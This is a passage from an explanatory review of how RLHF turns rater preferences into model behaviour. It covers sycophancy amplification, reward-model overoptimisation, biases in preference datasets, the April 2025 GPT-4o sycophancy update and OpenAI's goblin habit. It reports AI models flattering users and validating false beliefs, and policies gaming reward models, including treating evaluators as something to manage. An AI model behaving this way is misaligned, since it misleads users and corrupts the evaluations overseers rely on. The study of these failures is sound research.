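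The shortcut can also get the direction wrong, because strong pressure favours whichever group contains the highest scores, even if they are rare. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small construction. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 10% of corrections score 2 and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.2, so weak pressure increases it. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees 42% of the time at $\lambda=1$, but only 17% at $\lambda=3$. With the groups swapped, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers could make a policy more sycophantic after it had at first been learning to correct people.

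Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. An answer wins only if the other $N-1$ all score lower, so its chance of winning depends on $U$, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. Shapira and colleagues show that this selection changes a feature's average by $N$ times the feature's covariance with $U^{N-1}$. The formula for training has the same form with a different weight, but it describes an ideal that real algorithms approach, whereas the best-of-N formula is exact.

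Because $U$ records only the ranking, the size of the reward gap has no effect. In the muscle illustration, best-of-N returns a correction only when all $N$ answers are corrections, which happens with probability $0.7^N$. The agreement rate is therefore 76% with 4 answers and 96% with 9. These rates would be the same if the reward gap were 0.002 instead of 0.20, so in this respect best-of-N suppresses the minority view more than training does.

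### From rater bias to a reward gap

Optimisation enlarges a gap that is already in the reward. A programmed test would favour wrong answers only if its designer had made a mistake, but a reward model fitted to ratings that favours agreement most likely does so because the raters favoured it.

Shapira and colleagues make this precise with a measure of bias among raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can change the gap between the two groups' scores. For each such pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log odds, just as 55% became 0.20 in the muscle illustration. They then average over the pairs that the base policy would produce. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, and the reward model is flexible enough and has unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two groups. Rater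 bias therefore determines the direction in which weak optimisation moves the policy.

The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it need not favour one side of a debate. Raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a climate sceptic on one prompt and an answer that agrees with an alarmist on the next. Balancing the opinions expressed in the prompts would therefore not reduce the bias.

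A count of votes is a worse measure than the log odds. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of votes overall, but the average log odds are about −0.09, because each heavy defeat counts for much more than a narrow win. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to show that a majority for agreement does not guarantee a higher mean reward. This offers little reassurance, because with these numbers agreement falls only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.1, and then only slightly. At $\lambda=1$ it has risen from 30% to 37%, because training drops the bad agreeing answers and keeps the popular ones.

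The link between raters and reward also weakens when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses with inconsistent preferences among them, for which the bias measure is 0.32 in favour of agreement but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores favour correction by 0.07. They prove that the scores will still favour the same side as the raters if the bias is large compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs. If all the preference shares lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points is enough to remove this guarantee for a bias of 0.20, though the scores may well favour the same side anyway.

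Raters may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or more polite, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's false belief, so the answer that agrees looks correct to them. Because of this second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that feedback will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when a product asks its users for ratings.

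### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval, which draws partly on the benchmarks TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, including versions that put pressure on the model. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

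For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user's position in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

Answers that agreed with the user had a higher mean score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across the benchmarks and the three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, but optimisation acts on each prompt separately, so sound rewards on those prompts do little to stop training from reinforcing agreement on the others.

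To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers separated the prompts where the reward favoured agreement from the rest. They then applied best-of-N selection to a different model, a version of Llama 3 with instruction fine-tuning but no RLHF. As $N$ grew, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one.

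The best-of-N result is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it was expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The new finding is that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another model's. The PPO comparison involves a single pair of models and can't isolate the cause.

The figure of 30–40% is less secure. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone, length and confidence as well as in agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment, and some of the effect they measured may come from the reward models scoring encouraging prose higher. In at least one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which fits their definition badly because there is nothing to correct. Developers' own reward models are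 often much larger than the three tested and might behave differently, though the largest of the three did no better than the smallest.

### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the base policy did. There is exactly one, and developers could in principle reach it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to the prompt:

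$$c=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

In the muscle illustration, the penalty $c$ is 0.20 at every level of optimisation pressure. It cancels the reward gap, so the policy still agrees 30% of the time at every level, and the relative probabilities within each group are the same as RLHF would produce without the penalty. The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy but does not remove the sycophancy already in the base policy.

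A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Papadatos and Freedman found in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues later gave a justification for doing so, but left testing the practical benefit of the minimal penalty to future experiments.

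Penalising a policy for agreeing with users' false beliefs requires two things that developers may not have. They need a detector of agreement that stays accurate while the policy trains against it. Agreement can be subtle, for instance when an answer accepts the framing of a question without endorsing it outright. They also need to know which users are mistaken. That is easy for a quiz question, but a developer who could reliably identify the false belief about a contested medical claim could probably have rewarded the correct answer in the first place.

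### What comparisons cannot determine

So far we have assumed that the reward records raters' preferences exactly. In practice, many different rewards can fit the same comparisons, and some of these differences are harmless. For example, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the comparisons. It doesn't change the trained policy either, because every weight is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z$. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

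*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of ambiguity in general. A reward is *partially identifiable* when no amount of data from people could distinguish it from certain other rewards. Whether this matters depends on how the learned reward is used. There is no need to know which reward is true if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy.

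Suppose raters compare every possible pair of an agent's complete sequences of actions many times, and choose according to a Bradley-Terry rule. Their comparisons then determine the reward except in two respects. Reward can move between earlier and later steps, as long as this changes the total for every complete sequence by the same amount, and it can take any value in situations the agent can never reach. Neither affects which policy is best in the same environment.

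Comparisons show how much better one option is than another only if raters are inconsistent. A perfectly consistent rater always picks the better option, so the data look the same whether it is slightly better or much better. When raters waver, a 55/45 split indicates a small difference and a 90/10 split a large one. An agent that faces uncertainty needs to know the sizes of these differences as well as the order of the options. Someone who knows only that a rater prefers A to B and B to C can't tell whether the rater would choose B for certain over an even chance of A or C. The same is true in RLHF, because the trained policy depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and not just on their signs.

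These favourable results assume that the learning algorithm correctly models how raters make mistakes and that every pair receives unlimited comparisons. Skalse and colleagues say that neither assumption is realistic. They also warn that these results do not carry over when an agent learns its reward in one setting and then works in another where it can reach very different situations. The reward there will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's own tendencies.

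The comparisons used to train a chat model cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs of responses. Suppose that in every comparison, the correct answer was 200 words long and the wrong one 100, and that 75% of raters chose the correct one. A reward of 1.10 for being correct fits these data perfectly, and so does a reward of 1.10 for each extra 100 words. The two rewards have the same loss on every comparison, and a held-out test set with the same pattern couldn't distinguish them either.

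Suppose the base policy gives the short wrong answer 59% of the time and the correct one 40%. The remaining 1% of its answers are wrong and padded to 400 words, and by chance the raters saw none of these. The table shows the share of correct answers after training on each reward.

| Pressure $\lambda$ | Correct answers if the model learned correctness | Correct answers if the model learned length |
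|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 2 | 86% | 31% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

At low optimisation pressure either reward improves the policy, and a developer watching accuracy would see no problem. As the pressure rises, the length reward becomes harmful, because padded answers earn three times as much extra reward as correct ones and soon outnumber them. Unlike the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues catalogue, this one can be resolved. A few comparisons between padded wrong answers and correct ones would be enough, provided raters recognised the padded ones as wrong. But nobody knows to collect these comparisons until training has made such answers common.

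### Overoptimisation of reward models

Researchers call this rise and fall *overoptimisation*, a form of reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of it. The experiments are now four years old and used GPT-3 series models, but later work still builds on their design.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a model in place of human raters, because measuring true quality with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from InstructGPT, served as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 10% of which were kept for validation. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model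 could score any response, they could track the true reward throughout.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, both under reinforcement learning and under best-of-N. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, the curves followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ take different values for each method. The constant $a$ reflects how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and $b$ how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after looking at runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

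Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance. The penalty for divergence from the base policy worked like stopping training early, and gave no better gold score at a given divergence than training without it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues explained the curves by two kinds of error. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, some of the optimisation selects responses whose noise happens to be high. When the noise varies as much as the true reward and both are normally distributed, only half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The true reward still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain why it eventually falls. For it to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about responses unlike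 its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have wanted short ones.

Overoptimisation is a different problem from the amplification of rater bias, although both get worse with more optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues treat the gold model as correct by definition in their experiments, so only the proxy's departures from it count as errors. If the gold model had rewarded agreement with false beliefs, a perfect proxy would have rewarded it too, and the gold score would have kept rising as the policy became more sycophantic. They name this as the main limitation of their study. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

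*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The same formula fitted these methods well when a model judge's verdicts were used to measure quality, and overoptimization still occurred. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is only one of the available shortcuts. Models with less capacity relied on length more heavily.

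In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much the number of comparisons matters, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that any amount of optimisation achieved for each proxy. This peak grew extremely slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

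In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the divergence permitted during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Permitting less wastes information in the ratings, and permitting more risks overoptimisation. Their experiments strongly support this slow growth when the labels are free of noise. With noisy labels the fit is a little looser, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm does about as well. The experiments used no human raters and did not train a policy, but selected or reweighted samples from a fixed one.

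*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes part of the earlier account, in which the best achievable reward grows with the square root of the divergence. It gives an exact expression for the gain and rewrites it as a covariance under the base policy, which developers can estimate before training. For normally distributed rewards, the case that Aouad and colleagues analyse, the exact expression reduces to a square root, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. *Theoretical Limits* also proves that the true reward departs further from the ideal as the reward model's error grows and as the penalty weakens.

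The evidence on larger policies has shifted more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one overoptimised no more than the smaller. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding is based on only two sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards. NVIDIA has also recently seen larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in its reward models. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied were too weak to do.

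Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey evidence that this has begun, including models that treat the evaluator as something to manage separately from the task. They propose that every evaluator compresses a complicated objective into a simple score, so very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can earn the same reward. They also propose that stronger optimisation finds whichever response is easier to produce. This hypothesis organises the known cases well but makes few predictions precise enough to be proved wrong.

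Developers can reduce overoptimisation by collecting fresh ratings as the policy changes, or by combining several reward models and distrusting responses on which their scores disagree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that combining reward models helps, and Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Combining models works to the extent that they make different mistakes. Reward models trained on the same raters' choices would all learn the raters' preference for responses that agree with them, and averaging the scores would not remove that preference.

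## What human ratings have been found to reward

Developers have to find an unwanted preference in the rating data before they can address it in reward models, and reading the comparisons one by one is slow. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a popular public collection, contains 160,800 pairs of replies, and the two replies in a pair usually differ in many ways. Since 2024, researchers have built tools that infer raters' unwritten criteria from their choices.

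### Inferring criteria from choices

In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles and a model judge follows it when choosing between responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. For many pairs of responses, the researchers show a language model the pair and the rater's choice, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as choosing the more polite response. They group similar principles and keep one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the researchers discard any that pick the rejected response more often than the chosen one. If the final list captures the raters' criteria, a model judge that follows it should reproduce rater choices it hasn't seen.

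A model judge already shares many human preferences, so it might do well on this test while ignoring the list of principles. To check, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a small set of human comparisons. Without a list, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time. With principles inferred from 65 reversed choices, it agreed with held-out ones 66% of the time. In a repeat with five times as much data, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles clearly capture some information about the choices, but they leave much unexplained, since random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

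In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first identify how the two responses in each pair differ, then test which differences raters like. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, describes each difference using about 4 features from a set of 32. A language model names each feature after seeing five pairs in which that feature is strong, and the researchers drop any name that doesn't fit the feature in other pairs. They then use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when both responses are equally long.

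The analysis covered seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. In one dataset, some raters had also explained their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

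These methods can detect a preference only if the responses differ in the relevant way. Raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. If a quality never varies between the responses, the reward model's score for it isn't based on any evidence of what raters prefer.

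*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines the reward model as well as the data. It distinguishes *target features*, which developers intend to reward, from *spoiler features*, which the reward model picks up by accident. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the replies in HH-RLHF for 19 features, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the targets and the other 17 as possible spoilers. The researchers then measured how much each feature added to the scores of a small open reward model, before and after it trained on HH-RLHF.

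With the other features held equal, a harmless reply scored 0.85 lower than a harmful one before training on these human choices and 2.09 higher after it, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The training also reduced the credit for eloquence, one of the spoilers, from 1.40 to 0.81, so much of that credit came from earlier data. The label "spoiler" reflects the researchers' decision about what developers want. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech might well consider eloquence a target.

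### Length and formatting

Findeis and colleagues used their method to look for biases in more than 13,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Arena. They had GPT-4o-mini label which response in each pair had a given feature, and the table shows how often human raters preferred that response. 50% means the feature had no overall relation to their choices.

| Feature of the response | AlpacaEval | Arena | PRISM |
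|---|---|---|---|
| Overly long | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| More concise and structured | 47% | 43% | 43% |
| Contains redundant information | too few pairs | 40% | 35% |
| Uses a numbered list | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| Takes a definite stance without nuance | 59% | 57% | 49% |
| Overly general and vague | 30% | 27% | 26% |

The preference for length is modest, but it was relevant to 97% of the pairs from Arena and PRISM, so it would affect almost every comparison a reward model was trained on. The preference for numbered lists is stronger but applies to fewer pairs, from 12% in AlpacaEval to 46% in Arena. Raters favoured long responses but tended to reject redundant ones, perhaps because many of them wanted the extra content that usually comes with length.

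Formatting affects which response people choose even when the responses are equally long. On Arena, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, a split of roughly 60/40. This is close to the 62% for numbered lists in the table. On Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 points, a split of about 26/74. Being direct and on topic raised the chance of winning by only 36 points.

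These effects are large for training purposes. In the earlier illustration about muscle and fat, a 55/45 split was enough for strong optimisation to make one kind of answer almost universal. The measured effects are also averages over many prompts, so they can hide prompts where the preferred feature is unsuitable. Bullet points may help a reader compare hotels, but a policy that learns to prefer them everywhere will also use them in a letter of condolence.

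### Confidence and agreement

Raters often favour confident answers, though this depends on the conversation. In HH-RLHF, responses lost 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question, and gained 7 for giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points. But in PRISM, where the organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, responses lost 8 points for asserting definite opinions and 14 for declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic. PRISM's raters seem to have wanted a model that engaged with the subject and presented more than one view.

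A rater may be right to mark down a hesitant reply to an easy question, but Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF might then penalise hesitation on questions that nobody can answer. They cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human feedback is biased towards responses that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. Newer studies found similar biases but didn't all measure the same thing. Shapira and colleagues' figure of 30–40% of prompts was for agreement with a false belief. In Community Alignment, optimistic framing and leaving out criticism gained 12 points, a split of about 56/44. Reddit users, by contrast, preferred responses that took a critical stance.

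Optimism is only a rough proxy for agreement, because a cheerful answer can still contradict the user. The method in "What's in My Human Feedback?" is also poorly suited to finding agreement. Its autoencoder processes responses without their prompts, so it can detect agreement only when the wording of the response shows it. The paper also excludes factual questions, where agreement with a false belief is easiest to identify.

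A method that takes the prompt into account can do better. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) group prompts by the concepts they contain and look for features that separate chosen from rejected responses within each group. In Dolci, a widely used open dataset, this method flagged sycophancy in answers about physics. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the dataset's comparisons, the model was more likely than before to accept the premise of a speculative physics question and less likely to correct it.

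Bhalla and colleagues also checked how well such predictions match the changes that training produces. Predictions about features across the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes, and predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. However, the researchers used the same features to make the predictions and to measure the outcome, and they took the test prompts from the training dataset. The method also needs only a chosen and a rejected response, regardless of who or what did the choosing, so its success alone isn't evidence about human raters.

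### Features that raters value and features that merely accompany them

Suppose that raters care only about how complete an answer is, and that they pick the more complete answer two times in three. If the longer answer is the more complete one in 70% of pairs, it will win about 57% of the time, the same as Arena's rate in the table. An auditor who saw only the choices could not distinguish these raters from others who simply like long answers.

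*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, and would never suppose that the student chose Brown because it comes first alphabetically. A standard Bradley-Terry model lacks this background knowledge and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

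Responses in Community Alignment fared 34 points worse when they emphasised sustainability. The raters were probably marking down irrelevance rather than environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues looked at the conversations, sustainability generally had nothing to do with what the user had asked, and 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in an answer to someone who wants to reduce their household's emissions.

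Findeis and colleagues accept that their principles may not be the raters' actual reasons, because quite different lists of principles can explain the same choices equally well. They argue that an undesirable principle that fits the data is still a concern, since a reward model may learn the same principle from the data. The covariance formula for training supports their argument, as it implies that "overly long" responses can become more common even if no rater wanted them.

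Once a policy learns to pad its answers, it matters whether raters value completeness or merely like long answers. The difference also matters for fixing the problem, because a length penalty would do little harm if raters merely like length but could remove content that people want if they value completeness.

Statistical controls help only partly, because a regression can adjust only for what researchers have measured. On Arena, responses that avoided sexual descriptions did worse by 14 points, which might have been because voters disliked refusals. The effect remained when Movva and colleagues controlled for refusals and when they removed every pair containing one, so refusals do not explain it, but other factors still could.

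A better test is to change a response without changing its meaning. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the HH-RLHF pairs in a different tone, and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model agreed with the original human choice on 74% of pairs before the rewriting and 71% after. The odds that it would stop agreeing with the human choice rose by 13% when the chosen reply became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive. Positive tone therefore has some effect of its own on this reward model's scores. The experiment didn't test whether it has the same effect on people, since no rater saw the rewritten replies. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare two versions of an answer that differ in a single feature.

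After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model in that study still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may come from careless or nearly arbitrary choices by the raters. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two replies in 73% of all pairs. In the other pairs, its choice matched the human rater's 86% of the time when the reward model had agreed with the rater both before and after training, but only 34% of the time when the reward model had disagreed both times. The low agreement could also come from a bias that the two models share and people don't. A developer who treats every disagreement as the reward model's mistake, or every disagreement as noise, will sometimes be wrong.

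### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also collect ratings from ordinary users, who press thumbs up or thumbs down without instructions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

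In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, adds that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that this had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

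OpenAI only partly blamed the thumbs ratings. The update also included changes to the use of memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so the size of its contribution is unknown. The case fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but doesn't test it.

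OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. In an A/B test, the company gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they use it. The users in this test seemed to like the new model. A check that relies on users' approval is unlikely to catch a model that has become too good at winning it. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

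Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but this rule had too little influence on the combined reward to prevent the change. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

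### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a less harmful habit in more detail. OpenAI's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the creatures appeared mostly for users who had selected the optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other responses.

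The published parts of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt include instructions to use playful language but don't mention creatures. To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

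That figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured outputs with creatures, and it doesn't show how strong the preference was. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or the playful writing in which they tended to appear. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures, and for training purposes this is true in either case. But the post doesn't say that the reward came from human ratings. It could have come from a model judge following written instructions, so the case is evidence about implicit incentives in general and can't be counted as a finding about human raters.

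OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the prompt. Developers also fine-tune models on earlier models' outputs, which can pass on a habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

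OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5 on data that contained the habit, so removing the reward didn't remove it from that model. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool.

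### Editing what a preference model has learned

Developers can repair a preference by changing the data. Movva and colleagues tried this with refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning on Arena by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the clearest cases, one response properly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory signals.

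The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Arena comparisons in which this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. The model's accuracy on a set of safety tests rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably change. Because the experiment changed the labels directly, it gives firm evidence that a modest number of choices had been teaching the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. However, the new labels replace the users' preferences with the developer's judgement, which may be justified for safety but would be harder to defend for a matter of taste.

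"Anatomy of Post-Training" compares four ways to stop a policy from learning an unwanted feature without relabelling the data. Let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the feature.

- *Reward shaping* replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)-\eta\,s(x,y)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement has the same form.
- *Data filtering* removes the examples, or just the words, in which the feature accounts for the choice.
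- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted feature. Because the instruction already makes the feature likely, the policy has less need to change its general behaviour to produce it. Developers remove the instruction afterwards.
- *Activation steering* works on the same principle, but the developer pushes the model's internal activity towards the feature during training instead of asking for it in words.

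To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues trained bad habits into a model by altering about 5% of its training data. The habits included mentioning goblins in answers, being overconfident and avoiding conflict. All four methods could reduce the habits, though filtering out individual words worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words. The researchers then tested the methods on formatting habits that the model picked up from the real Dolci data, such as bold text, emoji and tables. Filtering words and shaping the reward most reliably returned these habits to their earlier level, generally without reducing the model's accuracy. The results varied considerably with the detector used to measure each feature.

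The target in these formatting experiments was the rate at which the model used each feature before training on the comparisons. That target is convenient, but it is only right if the whole increase was unwanted. If some readers prefer a table for comparing prices, the repair removes those tables too.

Wojtowicz and colleagues try to find out which features matter by asking the person who made the choice. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and the researchers condense these into a short list of named dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films. They find the direction in the preference model's embeddings for each dimension and let the model learn only from those directions. After each choice, the person can see what the model has inferred about their tastes and correct it.

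They tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices per person. Restricting the model to ten named dimensions improved its predictions of a person's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation in the data. Restricting the model to plausible reasons therefore doesn't seem to have reduced its accuracy.

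Corrections had less consistent effects. When people could accept or remove each inference, predictions improved by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve for films. When they could instead choose among five levels, from wanting to skip something to loving it, predictions improved by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. In both versions, people preferred the corrected summaries of their taste in films, even though accepting or removing inferences had not improved the predictions. When people approve a description of their preferences, they are giving a kind of rating, which can diverge from accuracy as other ratings do.

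The experiments with people did not cover chatbot answers, which are probably a harder case. The researchers did apply their method to a collection of such answers, and it produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure and clarity. Together these captured about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. A preference model restricted to those dimensions would be easy to inspect, but it would ignore most of the differences between answers.

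## Judging outputs after they are produced

A shopper asks a chatbot which of three televisions to buy. She needs one with 8K resolution and would like to pay as little as possible. The developer can set a criterion before the chatbot answers, such as whether it names the cheapest set with 8K. A rater can instead read the finished answer and decide how good it is. Or the shopper can rate the advice after the television arrives.

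Standard RLHF relies on people to rate answers after the model has produced them. This is *ex post judgement*, the evaluation of an output once it exists by someone not bound to criteria fixed beforehand. Raters do have written instructions, but they still decide much of how to weigh an answer's strengths and weaknesses. A rater gives *foresight feedback* when they have to guess how the answer's advice will turn out, and *hindsight feedback* when they have seen the results.

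### Recognising what nobody had defined

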